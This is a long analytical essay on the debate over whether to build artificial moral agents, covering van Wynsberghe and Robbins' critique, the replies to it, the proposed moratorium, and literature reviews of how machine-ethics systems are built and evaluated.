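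Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, then at the Technical University of Delft, published "Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents" online in 2018 and in print in 2019. They wanted to shift the burden of proof, so that machine ethicists would have to justify moral machines before anyone sold them. They didn't try to prove that such machines would be a disaster, and they set aside whether anyone could build them, and how.

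"Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents", by van Wynsberghe and Robbins, says that machine ethicists have offered six reasons for building moral machines, but discusses seven under separate headings. The seven reasons are that moral machines are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, that complex robots will need morals of their own, that the public would trust such robots more, that the robots could refuse to let people misuse them, that they would reason about morality better than we do, and that building them would teach us about morality. The abstract leaves out complexity, and the conclusion leaves out harm. The count is six if the last two reasons are treated as one, but Formosa and Ryan, who replied to the paper, count seven.

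There were three main replies to the critique. Poulsen and seven colleagues answered it reason by reason, each giving their own views except the two Andersons, who wrote together. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defended all seven reasons in some form and answered nine objections to building such machines. Chomanski (2020), in *Should Moral Machines be Banned?*, replied in the journal that had published the critique and focused on its call for a moratorium.

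Someone replying to an objection can rebut it, concede it, or change the subject by defending something the objector never attacked.

### Being in a moral situation and having a moral role

Wallach and Allen called artificial moral agents "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable", because robots were moving into places where their actions matter morally. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agreed that robots would keep entering hospitals and armies, but denied that the robots would therefore need to reason about ethics. If every machine that could harm someone needed to reason about ethics, then every industrial robot would need to, and so would an internet-connected fridge if harm includes leaking personal data.

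Their main argument is that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. A care home that brings in a therapy dog makes sure the dog is safe, but nobody expects the dog to think about right and wrong. Their other example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's breathing and speech to estimate the risk of a heart attack. Lives depend on the call, but Corti only passes its estimate to the operator, who decides what to do and so keeps the moral role.

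1. A machine in a morally charged situation either has a moral role there or does not.
2. If it has one, people chose to give it one, and Corti shows that they could have chosen otherwise.
3. If it has none, it needs moral reasoning no more than the hospital's coffee machine does.
4. So moral machines are not inevitable, however many robots enter hospitals.

Several defenders conceded the conclusion. Winfield, Poulsen's co-author, agreed that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable, though he thought that implicit ones are and welcomed them. Poulsen also rejected inevitability as a reason, but argued that healthcare will need moral machines because there are too few carers. This changes the subject, because a shortage of carers shows that patients need more help, which a hospital could also address by paying carers better.

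The Andersons replied that they had meant something different. They said that machines that act on their own in ethically significant ways are inevitable, so machine ethics will inevitably be needed. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins had denied that the second claim follows from the first, and the Andersons gave no new argument in their reply that it does.

Fabio Fossa, a philosopher in the same group, came closest to a rebuttal. He pointed out that Corti isn't autonomous, because it only supports a human operator. If a city automated its whole emergency service, including the decision about who gets an ambulance, the system would take over the operator's moral role, whether or not anyone intended this. Its designers could then ignore the moral side of the job or try to design for it.

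Fossa is right that giving a machine a moral role need not be a separate decision from automating a task. He also admits that we could forbid automating such tasks, but thinks it naive to expect people to decide this on moral grounds alone. His claim is therefore a prediction about what people will choose. Two other contributors, Erica Neely and Ben Byford, made much the same prediction when they said it was already too late to stop. They may be right, but a prediction that people will build moral machines is a reason to prepare for them, and Formosa and Ryan concede that inevitability does not count in favour of building them.

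### Safe machines and moral machines

The second reason is that robots will be able to hurt people, and moral reasoning would help prevent this. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answered that we already know how to deal with dangerous machines. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and we keep chainsaws away from small children. They argued that machine ethicists who want to prevent harm should build safe robots and call them safe, and that those who want more than safety should say what it is.

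Defenders of moral machines have given examples of how acting morally differs from being safe. Fossa imagined a very weak but clear-thinking patient who decides to stop eating. A robot that keeps feeding her without hurting her is perfectly safe, yet it wrongs her, or at least does something we would condemn in a nurse. The Andersons added that a robot looking after a small child might be right to push him over, hurting him a little, to stop him from running in front of a car.

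Formosa and Ryan turned such examples into a general answer. Safety is not enough, they argued, in three kinds of case:

- the machine would let someone come to harm by doing nothing;
- it has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robot triage nurse would;
- safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse her pills.

Even then, they would give the machine moral reasoning only if leaving the decision to a person was impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

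This is the most successful rebuttal in the exchange because it answers the question van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked. But it shows only that we want more than safety from a robot, and designers might be able to provide the rest themselves, as Alejandro Rosas, one of Poulsen's colleagues, explained. Programmers can use ethical principles to work out what a care robot should do in each situation, then give the robot only those instructions. A feeding robot, for example, could have a rule to stop whenever a competent patient refuses. It would be an implicit ethical agent, like Moor's cash machine, and Rosas thought the robots of his time needed nothing more sophisticated.

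The case for explicit moral reasoning therefore depends on situations that designers can't foresee. The third reason, complexity, is that such situations will become more common as robots grow more complicated and harder to predict. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that we can limit where these machines work. AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, makes moves its designers can't predict, but it harms nobody because it only plays Go.

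Formosa and Ryan replied that driverless cars would be useless if we confined them as tightly as AlphaGo. Robbins had by then developed the idea of limiting machines under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a box, so we don't need a humanoid robot moving plates around the kitchen. Driverless cars could similarly be confined to zones with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan objected that people outside the zones would still be exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that even inside a zone a car could break down or a person could wander in.

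Railways have long worked rather like this. Fences and signals prevent most of the hard choices train drivers might face, though not all of them, and we accept that trains can't take us to our front doors. Envelopment is therefore a real alternative, but it limits what a machine can do, and that is a much bigger drawback for cars than for a medication robot that works only on wards where a nurse is within call. Formosa and Ryan rebut the claim that we can always solve the problem by limiting the machine, but we may often be able to. Winfield conceded more than they did, writing that all robots are unpredictable because the world is, so complexity is no special reason to give them morals.

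Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worried that the word "moral" would lead users to believe that a robot cared about them. Neely answered that utilitarian, Kantian and virtue theories don't require a moral agent to have feelings. She may be right about the theories, but her answer doesn't address what a lonely patient will believe when a salesman tells her the robot is moral. The other defenders disagreed among themselves. The Andersons thought it wrong to fool vulnerable people into believing that robots have feelings for them, while Rosas was happy for care robots to imitate feelings as long as they really followed moral principles. Fossa would stop calling the machines "agents" but keep the word "moral".

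### Trust and misuse

Some machine ethicists expected that people would trust robots more if the robots had morals. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked whom or what people would be trusting. If people are to trust the algorithm, it has to be open to inspection. If they are to trust the designers, the designers need a code of conduct, and if they are to trust the way the robot was developed, we need standards and certificates like those for Fairtrade goods. A company could do all of this for a robot with no moral reasoning. They also noticed that the appeal to trust conflicts with another reason given for building moral machines, which is that robots are becoming too complex to predict. It is odd to tell the public that a machine is unpredictable and ask them to trust it.

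Most defenders conceded at least part of this. Winfield doubted that morals would increase trust, and said nobody could know without field trials. He thought an elderly woman would benefit more from being able to ask her robot why it had just done something and get an answer in plain language. Formosa and Ryan concluded that trust counts neither for nor against moral machines. In one of their examples, morals make a machine harder to predict. An ordinary bomb explodes unless it is faulty, but a weapon with ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child.

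Rosas was the main exception among Poulsen and colleagues. He saw no conflict between complexity and trust. He argued that unpredictability becomes morally risky only in robots that have a general understanding of the world but no moral guidance, and that giving them guidance would make them more trustworthy. His rebuttal, however, concerns robots far more capable than any that existed when he wrote.

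*Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* surveyed ordinary people about robots in several kinds of work. Sixteen participants, or 19 per cent, raised concerns about robots and morality. One wanted robots to have enough morality to stop people from using them to hurt others, but then wondered what right and wrong are. Another thought that "individuals" whom nobody can hold accountable should not make moral decisions. A few comments can't settle the matter, but they suggest a robot with morals could worry people as much as reassure them.

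The participant who wanted robots to stop their users from hurting others gave the fifth reason for building moral machines. In the film *Robot & Frank* (2012), a retired burglar persuades his robot to help him steal again, and a moral robot would presumably refuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins objected that such refusals limit people's freedom, and that what counts as misuse is often unclear. They imagined a woman who has been drinking with her partner when he becomes violent. She runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects the alcohol and the engine won't start. In a less dramatic example, an elderly person asks a robot to fetch a fourth glass of wine.

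Formosa and Ryan argued that the breathalyser example instead supports building moral machines. The car leaves the woman in danger because it has no morals, they said, and only a machine that could consider her reasons might let her escape. This is a fair rebuttal, although a drunk driver could also learn to tell such a car, falsely, that he was fleeing for his life.

The defenders disagree about whether the robot should fetch the wine. Adam Poulsen would design the robot to always put wellbeing before pleasure. Formosa and Ryan would usually have it fetch the wine, out of respect for the person's choice. Neely thought the answer depends on what the robot is for. If its owner has asked it to look after her health, it should probably refuse, but if it simply does her fetching, it should bring the wine, just as a mechanical grabber would. The Andersons would want her doctor's instructions,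 and if she was drinking heavily, the robot might have to contact the doctor and refuse. All four answers are sensible but different, which supports the claim that it is hard to say what a good robot would do here. Formosa and Ryan point out that the decision is no easier for a human carer, so the example is more an objection to robots that are confident about such decisions than to moral robots.

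Neely called preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason" to build moral machines, since people can misuse almost anything. Winfield went further than the critics. He and a colleague had turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than a line of its code. A moral machine has to represent what would harm people in order to avoid it, so a hacker who reverses its preferences gets a machine that is good at harming them.

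### Better judges and better theories

Gips had imagined robots as moral saints, and the philosopher Eric Dietrich had even suggested that humans should leave the planet to machines that would behave better. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a more modest case for military robots, arguing that they would not rape or pillage as some soldiers do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raised three doubts about whether machines could be morally superior to us.

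1. A machine can be better than us only by some standard, and philosophers disagree about whether there are moral truths and how we could know them.
2. Emotions may be a necessary part of moral judgement, and machines have none.
3. Even if machines judged better, people who left moral decisions to them might lose their own moral skills, a worry they took from the philosopher Shannon Vallor.

The first two are more about whether anyone could build such a machine than whether anyone should, although van Wynsberghe and Robbins had excluded feasibility from their scope.

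Rosas rebutted the first. Hardly anyone would dismiss human rights and democratic law as fictions because philosophers argue about moral truth, so we already share some standards that a machine could meet. We can also tell that one nurse is kinder than another without settling that argument. Formosa and Ryan argued instead that a driverless car would have time to take moral considerations into account, whereas a human driver with a split second to choose between hitting a child and hitting a tree acts on instinct. They thought this alone could make the car's decision better, and that they didn't need to assume there are moral truths. But the extra consideration helps only if the car considers the right things. A car that spent its split second working out which pedestrian was richest would be worse than a driver who simply swerved, so Formosa and Ryan still need something like Rosas's shared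 standards.

On emotions, the Andersons answered that feelings often lead people to behave badly, and that a robot needs only to recognise other people's feelings and respond to them properly. Formosa and Ryan argued that humans may need emotions to decide well but machines do not. Neither reply shows that a machine without feelings would respond properly, so Véliz's objection remains. Winfield conceded that existing machines are no better than people at moral reasoning, and he doubted that even Moor's full ethical agents would be.

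Poulsen compared the worry that we would lose moral skills to Socrates' claim that writing would make people forgetful, which Poulsen said nobody had ever shown to be true. But Socrates may have been partly right, since few of us can recite a long poem from memory, though we think the loss was worth it. Losing the ability to notice that a patient is frightened would be harder to accept. Neely doubted that we would hand over all our moral decisions to machines, just as she doesn't hand over all her arithmetic to a calculator.

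Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, warns against comparing the automation of moral deliberation with the use of calculators. Everyone agrees what a calculator should show for 7 × 8, and anyone who doubts the answer can work it out on paper. But a patient's relative who asks a machine whether to insist on treatment can check its answer only against her own judgement, which she may have stopped practising.

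Formosa and Ryan conceded that the worry is serious, but saw it as a reason to be careful about which decisions we hand over to machines. One moral machine in a laboratory deprives nobody of practice, and when there is no hurry, a machine could advise people and leave the decision to them.

The last reason is that trying to build moral machines would improve our understanding of morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that builders work from ethical theories, which have little to do with how people make moral judgements. Psychologists have found that emotions, our evolutionary past and irrelevant details of the situation influence these judgements, so we learn little about them from a robot that follows Kant.

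Their objection works against anyone who hopes to learn moral psychology by programming Kant, but not against Gips, who hoped to find gaps in theories of how people *ought* to judge. Formosa and Ryan cited the principle that the Andersons' program had extracted from expert judgements, but admitted that somebody might have found it without a machine. Winfield said his own experiments with simple robots had taught him that it is a fallacy to think a robot can resolve ethical dilemmas better than a human. If so, building machines to learn about ethics has already helped to undermine the previous reason for building them, that they might make better moral decisions than people.

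The objection to this last reason is therefore the weakest of the seven. But the reason supports only research, and a laboratory can learn everything Winfield learned without selling any robots.

### Robots as tools

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had opposed moral machines on different grounds in her essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*. As van Wynsberghe and Robbins summarise it, people will own robots and be responsible for them, so designers should keep robots in the service of their users and avoid making them moral agents. Formosa and Ryan discuss two worries she added later, that people may blame the robot when they should blame its makers, and that it would be wrong to make a machine that could suffer.

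Formosa and Ryan replied that a simple moral machine can still be a tool. Their example was a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if it can't avoid a crash, swerves towards the smaller group. They called this car a very basic explicit ethical agent, and nobody wrongs it by using it to get to work. It would be wrong to treat a conscious machine as a slave, but they thought this was no more a reason against building one than against having children.

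The comparison with children is weak. Parents can't have a child who is incapable of suffering, but a company can build a care robot that can't suffer and still gives the patient her pills. Bryson's point about suffering therefore stands, though it applies only to machines that might be conscious, and Formosa and Ryan mostly set those machines aside.

Their answer about blame is better. A dog's owner can be responsible for what it does without fully controlling it, and the law could likewise make the owners or manufacturers of driverless cars responsible, perhaps through compulsory insurance. They conceded that some people would still want to see an individual punished. But victims of moral machines could still be compensated if such a law were passed.

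Fossa doubted that Bryson, Johnson or Tonkens opposed the kind of machine he had in mind, which does its job within moral limits set by people and isn't responsible for anything. The Andersons also wanted the blame for a robot's bad behaviour to fall on its designers and builders, and were glad that robots are not full moral agents. Bryson could accept a robot that backs off when a patient refuses and whose manufacturer is responsible for its mistakes. Her main objection would be to calling it a moral agent.

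Stephen Cave and colleagues (2019), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, weighed the reasons for the research against its dangers, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins had not attempted. They thought there were good initial reasons to pursue it, since it might improve the behaviour of both machines and people. They also identified four risks: the machines might fail or be corrupted, they might push aside other people's values, builders might create machines that can themselves be wronged, and people who relied on the machines might become less able to act as moral agents.

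The risk to other people's values gets little attention in the rest of the exchange. At present, nurses differ slightly on when to accept a refusal, and a patient who thinks one nurse is too pushy can ask for another. If a thousand hospitals bought the same robot, they would all get the same view. That might be fairer, but any mistake in the robot's principles would be much harder to escape.

### The moratorium

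Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ended by asking for a moratorium on the commercialisation of "robots claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". This would let academics keep studying the issues while protecting users and the wider public from the technology.

Winfield called a moratorium premature, because the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes and nobody had begun to develop them commercially. This is a weak objection, since a moratorium is least disruptive before production begins. He also wanted a public consultation before such machines went into use and stricter regulation afterwards than for other robots, so his position was closer to the critics' than his objection suggests.

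Chomanski objected to the proposed moratorium and made a presumptive case for allowing sales, one that holds unless someone gives a good enough reason against it. One of his objections is that a ban would be paternalistic, because it would protect willing buyers by taking away their choice. If the danger is that companies will mislead buyers, governments have other remedies. A ban would also restrict the freedom of people who want to make such machines for a living. He claimed that anyone who relies on paternalism has more to justify, not that paternalism is always wrong.

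This rebuttal works for willing buyers, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins also wanted to protect people affected by a machine they didn't choose. A hospital would buy the medication robot and the patient might have no say, so protecting her from the hospital's choice isn't paternalistic.

Chomanski's presumption in favour of sale exposes a larger gap in their argument. If all seven reasons for building moral machines are bad, that shows only that nobody has yet given a good reason to build them, not that governments should stop anyone from selling them. Many products are sold that nobody has a good reason to make, and we normally ban a product because it is dangerous. Medicines are an exception, since a company has to show that a new drug works and is acceptably safe before selling it. A robot that decides whether to override a patient's refusal is more like a drug than an ordinary product,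 so the burden of proof could reasonably fall on its maker. But this argument depends on what the robot does to patients, so it would apply equally to a dangerous care robot with no morals.

The wording is also a problem, because a moratorium on robots that *claim* to reason ethically would let a company sell the same machine if it stopped calling it ethical. That would resolve the complaint about misleading language without making patients any safer.

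Herzog gives the kind of argument the moratorium needed. He accepts that research on moral machines poses no direct significant threat, but argues against putting early versions to practical and economic use because of their possible effects on society. In one thought experiment, people can buy a copy of their own moral outlook to make decisions for them, and gain an advantage in what he calls "moral efficiency". Those who can't afford a copy fall further behind. This is a possible harm, not just a missing benefit, though the thought experiment doesn't show how likely it is.

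### What the exchange changed

Formosa and Ryan quote the demand for better reasons at the start of their paper and say that they are trying to meet it. Their position is narrower than some of the claims under attack. They reject both the idea that every machine capable of harming us should reason morally and the idea that none should. In their view, a toaster should just be safe, a driverless car should eventually be able to make moral choices, and people may want to keep the final decision about weapons for themselves. In 2021 Sison and Redín reviewed the same reasons and rejected this defence of them, but accepted that we should judge moral machines case by case.

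The critique does not fully explain this. The Andersons already wanted to keep humans in charge where ethicists disagree, and Adam Poulsen was already designing care robots with limited moral freedom. None of the eight contributors to Poulsen and colleagues' paper reported giving up a project because of the critique. They conceded its objections to several of the reasons for building moral machines but still agreed that the research was worthwhile, which suggests that some of those reasons had never motivated their work.

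The proposed moratorium has had much less influence. As of October 2026, no government or company appears to have adopted it, and even Chomanski's commentary arguing against it has attracted little notice. PhilArchive lists one later work that cites the commentary, though such lists miss many citations. Companies have meanwhile sold chatbots that answer moral questions, but they mostly market them as assistants, not moral agents, so the moratorium as van Wynsberghe and Robbins worded it might not have covered them.

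## What reviews of the literature show about builders and critics

Only eleven people wrote the three main replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, and all of them chose to join the argument. A debate this small can continue while most researchers build moral machines without reading any of it. Literature reviews cover far more people, including builders who have never answered a critic, so they give a better idea of how builders usually treat the questions of coherence, feasibility and desirability. But a review covers only the papers its reviewers chose, and most reviewers of machine ethics have concentrated on machines and left out most of the philosophy.

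### What builders have built

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, tried to find every published attempt to put ethics into a machine. The team included ethicists and computer scientists. They searched eight databases for "implementation" together with any of seven names for the field, such as "machine ethics", "artificial morality" and "artificial moral agents". They kept 37 of the 706 results. They then checked related work and other papers by the same first authors until they found nothing new that qualified, ending with 49 papers that described 48 machines.

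To qualify, a paper had to be mainly about ethical behaviour and describe a system, or a language for representing ethical cases, in enough detail for someone to implement it. The team left out whole books, theses and any paper that discussed machine ethics only in theory.

Two philosophers and a computer scientist then classified the machines by the type of ethical theory behind them. After several rounds of discussion they still disagreed about four of the papers, which they labelled ambiguous. They also sent a draft to 45 of the builders. Of the eighteen who replied, six accepted the classification and twelve suggested changes or extra citations, mostly minor.

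| Type of ethical theory | Entries |
|---|---|
| Rules or duties | 15 |
| Consequences | 9 |
| Judging case by case, without general principles | 2 |
| Two or more theories combined | 12 |
| Left for the user to choose | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 8 |

The entries add up to 50 because a 2004 paper by the Andersons describes two programs, one utilitarian and one based on W. D. Ross's duties. No machine relied on virtue ethics alone. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest this is because virtue ethics concerns a person's character, and it is hard to say what character a machine has.

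Most of the machines were top-down, which leaves them open to the objection that nobody can write moral judgement down as rules. Machine ethicists can answer by pointing to machines that learn from cases, but only about a tenth of the papers that the Zürich team found used learning alone. The latest of those papers date from 2018.

The machines also relied on people more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Only 27 per cent could process their input automatically. For the rest, a person first had to translate the situation into logic, numbers or a structured description. MedEthEx also relied on a person to score each duty.

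*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. The review considered papers published before 4 January 2024, and its search of seven databases produced 605 results. The number of relevant papers rose after 2020 and peaked in 2023. It is less clear how many papers were reviewed, because the introduction gives 62, the caption to the selection diagram gives 48, and the tables cite 50 different papers. "About fifty" is safer than either stated figure.

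Many of these builders put the ethics into the reward. In a simple version, the program maximises

R = R_task + w × R_ethics

where R_task is the reward for doing the job, R_ethics is the reward or penalty for the moral quality of what it does, and *w* is the weight that ethics gets. Two of the papers used a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, in which it is wrong to eat the ghosts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eating a ghost earns 200 for the task and −1 for ethics. If *w* is 100, each ghost is still worth 100 overall, and the program learns to eat them. If *w* is 300, each ghost costs it 100, and it learns to leave them alone.

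Other builders treat ethics as a constraint, so the program must avoid forbidden situations but gets no reward for behaving well. Still others use inverse reinforcement learning, in which the program infers from an expert's behavior what reward the expert seems to be pursuing.

In every version, somebody has to decide what counts as wrong, and in the weighted version somebody also has to choose *w*. Vishwanath and colleagues found that most of the papers did not explicitly state their ethical specification, and that most did not say whose ethics the program was meant to follow. The reviewers therefore assigned the theories. They counted work as deontological, meaning based on duties, if the builders had encoded rules or norms, and as consequentialist if the paper mentioned none. Their table lists eleven consequentialist papers, but because of this default we can't conclude that eleven teams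 had considered consequentialism and accepted it.

They warn builders against "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods that depend on their developers' moral sensibilities. Such methods are also harder to criticise. Powers had said he wanted a Kantian machine, so Tonkens could ask whether Kant would have allowed it. A critic can't do this when a builder puts a moral view into a reward function without stating it.

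### How builders test their machines

Over half of the papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed had no evaluation or only an informal one. In an informal evaluation, the builders describe how the machine handles an example or two, or report that its results look reasonable. About half of the remaining papers used tests, and the others used formal proofs. There were no benchmarks, which are standard sets of cases with agreed answers for comparing systems.

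The Zürich team partly excuse this by explaining why such tests are hard to design. There is a fact about whether a photograph shows a giraffe, so we can check whether a program has classified it correctly. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts of this kind, and even those who believe there are admit they can be hard to know. The team considered three substitutes.

- **Ordinary people's opinions** vary between cultures, and a majority can be badly wrong, as when most people in much of the world accepted slavery.
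- **Experts in ethics** disagree about fundamental questions, and some philosophers doubt that they are experts at all.
- **The law** says nothing about most everyday moral choices. It is usually legal to lie, but nobody wants a care robot that lies all day.

This comes close to a negative answer to the feasibility question, because nobody can show that a machine makes good moral decisions without being able to say what a good moral decision is. But the team think the difficulty has limited practical importance. They argue that hard dilemmas are rare in ordinary life and that people largely agree about the rest, so builders can restrict their machines to everyday situations. They recommend that experts in each domain collect typical cases and the answers they agree on.

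Such a benchmark would be very useful to builders, but it could hide evidence against them. Suppose nurses look at 500 cases in which a patient refuses her medication and agree about 300. A benchmark made from the 300 would show which robot matches the nurses best. It would leave out the 200 cases on which they disagree, the ones that bear on whether there is a stable judgement for a robot to learn. Publishing the rate of disagreement alongside the benchmark would solve this with very little extra work.

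Testing had not improved much by the time of the later reviews. Vishwanath and colleagues found that few teams working on reinforcement learning shared a test setting, so builders generally compared an ethical program with one that made no attempt at ethics, and seldom with a rival method. A program with a penalty for stealing would be expected to steal less than one without it. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) still found no standard measure of performance. They report that many researchers invent their own criteria and that some don't evaluate their systems at all.

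These reviews aren't entirely independent. Nallur (2020) discussed selected prominent machines and how their builders evaluated them, without attempting a systematic search. Yu and colleagues surveyed leading AI conferences and journals. Vishwanath and colleagues note that the papers in these two surveys overlap significantly with those in the Zürich survey. So if all three surveys find the same weakness, they have largely found it in the same machines.

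Vishwanath and colleagues, who reviewed the work on reinforcement learning, raised a more basic doubt about what the tests measured. In many of the papers, the program moved around a grid of squares, some of which were forbidden. The reviewers often found it hard to see these examples as specifically about ethics. They looked more like safe reinforcement learning, an established technique for keeping a program out of dangerous states. Another paper described a robot chef that learns to cook what its owner likes, which has little to do with morality.

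We can make their doubt clearer by changing the labels. Suppose a robot on a hospital ward learns to avoid squares that represent the bedsides of patients who have asked to be left alone. If we relabel those squares "wet floor", the program, its training and its score stay the same. The result shows that the robot can learn to avoid what somebody has forbidden, which hardly anyone had doubted.

A general technique can serve a moral purpose, but the experiment tested only the technique. To test moral judgement, the builder could leave the squares unlabelled and see whether the robot can tell which patients should be left alone. A few of the reviewed papers used examples with clear moral content, including one about patients' consent to treatment. The only family of examples that several teams had adopted concerned sharing resources fairly among a group.

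Vishwanath and colleagues found that existing techniques for safe and constrained learning can produce much of what builders call ethical behaviour. They advise researchers to treat this as established and to concentrate on how to represent ethics as objectives and constraints. This is a sensible way to avoid publishing the same result repeatedly, but it is also a recommendation to refine machine ethics, since it depends on the assumption that ethics can be represented this way.

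### What builders say about moral agency

Tolmeijer and colleagues knew the philosophical debate about moral agency well. They introduced "artificial moral agent" as a term for a machine with ethics in its programming, then asked whether the term was appropriate. They described the views of Moor, Himma, Floridi and Sanders, Wallach and Allen, and Sullins, and complained that Moor never defines "moral agent". They doubted that everyone would call an autopilot an agent at all.

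They then stopped using the term to avoid assumptions about what an agent is, and they noted that "autonomous" meant different things in different papers. They wrote instead about "ethical machines", meaning machines with some ethical theory implemented in them. They did not classify the machines by degree of agency or autonomy, partly because this would have made a complicated scheme confusing and partly because the builders rarely discussed it.

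That last reason is the most direct evidence in any of these reviews that builders ignore the coherence question, but it is still fairly weak. "Rarely" is an impression rather than a count, and the survey doesn't identify which papers did discuss agency. More importantly, the team had already excluded purely theoretical papers, where researchers would normally discuss whether a machine can be a moral agent.

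Four of the Andersons' papers are in the survey, and all four describe programs. The survey leaves out Susan Leigh Anderson's chapters on free will, consciousness and whether a machine must be responsible for what it does, because they don't describe a machine. Someone who knew the Andersons only through the survey might conclude that they had never thought about these questions. Wendell Wallach also appears only as a builder, although he and Colin Allen gave a chapter of their book to whether robots can really be moral.

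A review of implementations can show that builders leave the coherence question out of the papers describing their machines, but not that the builders never asked it, let alone that nobody did.

The review of reinforcement learning had a slightly different limit, because it included position papers. Vishwanath and colleagues classify twelve of the papers as argument alone, without an experiment or a mathematical proof. But they describe these papers as theorising about how reinforcement learning could be used in machine ethics, and arguments about how to do something are refinement. The review may also have missed critics, because someone who thought it was a mistake to look for morality in a reward function might never have used its search terms.

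Tolmeijer and colleagues gave the desirability question somewhat more attention. They reported the view that machines shouldn't act on their own when people disagree about the right thing to do. They replied that deciding not to act is itself a moral decision, and that keeping driverless cars off the road would mean giving up a large reduction in accidents. This reply works better for cars than for the medication robot, because if a hospital doesn't let the robot decide whether to accept a patient's refusal, a nurse will decide.

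They also responded to Brundage's warning that a moral machine might lack the knowledge or computing power a situation demands. They said that keeping each machine to one domain would reduce some of these risks, and suggested that builders might prefer machines that support people's decisions over machines that decide alone. Only about 15 per cent of the papers they surveyed described a machine that judges a situation but leaves the action to a person.

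Some more recent works illustrate how differently researchers treat the coherence question, though there are far too few of them to give a rate. Zhong and colleagues set it aside. They list five major questions about AI and ethics, and build their survey around four:

- what it means to be ethical;
- who should decide this;
- how to implement the answer in a machine;
- how to check that the machine behaves accordingly.

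They consider the remaining question, how much autonomy AI agents can and should have in making ethical judgements, important but beyond their scope. They say the same of metaethics, which asks what moral claims are and what could make them true. Like Moor, they aim for explicit ethical agents, because machines can't yet think enough like humans.

The reviews treat even the question of what it means to be ethical as a practical one. They answer it mainly by listing what builders have used to guide their machines, such as Kant's categorical imperative, the laws of war, the British *Highway Code* and surveys of the public. This helps builders who want to know what is available. But knowing that a team has based a car on the *Highway Code* doesn't settle whether a car that obeys it has made a moral decision.

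Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025) compared machine ethics with AI alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. They described the shared aim as getting AI to behave morally. A researcher can pursue this aim without claiming that the AI is a moral agent, so the coherence question doesn't arise. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) addressed that question directly, but they assessed Floridi's theory, not a machine.

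Surveys written for builders do sometimes include criticism. Zhong and colleagues gave a paragraph to objections to Delphi, a program released in 2021 and trained on a huge collection of people's judgements about everyday situations. Talat and colleagues had argued that a record of how people judge can't simply be used as a guide to how they should judge, that moral questions aren't tests to pass, and that automating the answers discourages debate. These objections are to the whole approach, and a better data set wouldn't remove all of them. Builders who learn about their field from this survey will therefore know that someone has objected to the work itself.

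### A review of the arguments

Reiter, Norman and colleagues (2025), at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, selected papers in almost the opposite way. In *Artificial Moral Agents: Should Machines Take Ethical Responsibility?*, they looked for work that explicitly discussed moral agency and whether machines should make moral decisions, and they prioritized philosophical and ethical discussion over technical implementations and user studies. A single reviewer searched Google Scholar for three phrases, including "artificial moral agency", and then followed citations from one paper to the next.

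One literature review covered three foundational texts and ten papers published between 2017 and 2024. Of the ten, one openly favours developing artificial moral agents (Formosa and Ryan), two clearly oppose it (Sharkey; van Wynsberghe and Robbins) and seven are neutral.

This tally is not a reliable measure of opinion in the field, because the sample is tiny and a search that follows citations tends to find papers that mention one another. Two of the ten papers are the two sides of an exchange, and a third is by an earlier critic. Still, the tally confirms that people have published objections to machine ethics as a whole, which the Zürich survey could not have shown because of what it excluded.

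Reiter and colleagues count a paper as neutral if it neither supports nor opposes developing these machines. This classification concerns desirability, so a neutral paper can still deny that artificial moral agents could be moral agents. In one of the seven neutral papers, Hallamaa and Kalliokoski argue that such machines cannot take moral responsibility because they lack reflective self-control. If moral agents must be responsible, this argument implies that the answer to the coherence question is no.

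Another of the seven neutral papers is a 2020 survey of artificial moral agents. Reiter and colleagues quote its definition of such an agent as a virtual or physical agent "capable of engaging in moral behavior or at least of avoiding immoral behavior". A cash machine that hands over the right amount avoids immoral behaviour, so it seems to qualify if it counts as an agent. Artificial moral agents are obviously possible in this sense, so the survey's choice of definition settles the question of whether the idea is coherent.

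Its authors were not necessarily complacent, since they concluded that machines are a long way from being able to replace human judgement in difficult or ambiguous moral situations. Their reference list includes Brundage's paper on the limits of machine ethics and the critique by van Wynsberghe and Robbins, so at least one group of researchers who study implementations had come across the critics' work.

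Reiter and colleagues add their own requirements, which don't fit together well. They say that a moral agent must be accountable and deserve praise or blame, a view taken partly from Himma. They then adopt the three criteria that Floridi and Sanders used to argue that software can be a moral agent *without* deserving praise or blame. The medication robot might meet all three criteria even though no one could blame it, so it is unclear whether it would be a moral agent on the Karlsruhe account. Since even a review devoted to the concept combines two rival accounts of it, it would be unsurprising if engineers did too.

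Although the two reviews start from such different papers, they make similar practical suggestions. Reiter and colleagues conclude that these machines may be best as tools that assist people with ethical decisions, and the Zürich team also saw strong reasons to consider decision support. The idea is not a recent concession to critics, since Gips suggested in 1991 that a saintly robot might serve best as an adviser.

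### A study that could show more

Neither type of review can show whether builders read the critics. A citation study could, at least roughly. None appears to have been published, but one wouldn't be difficult to do.

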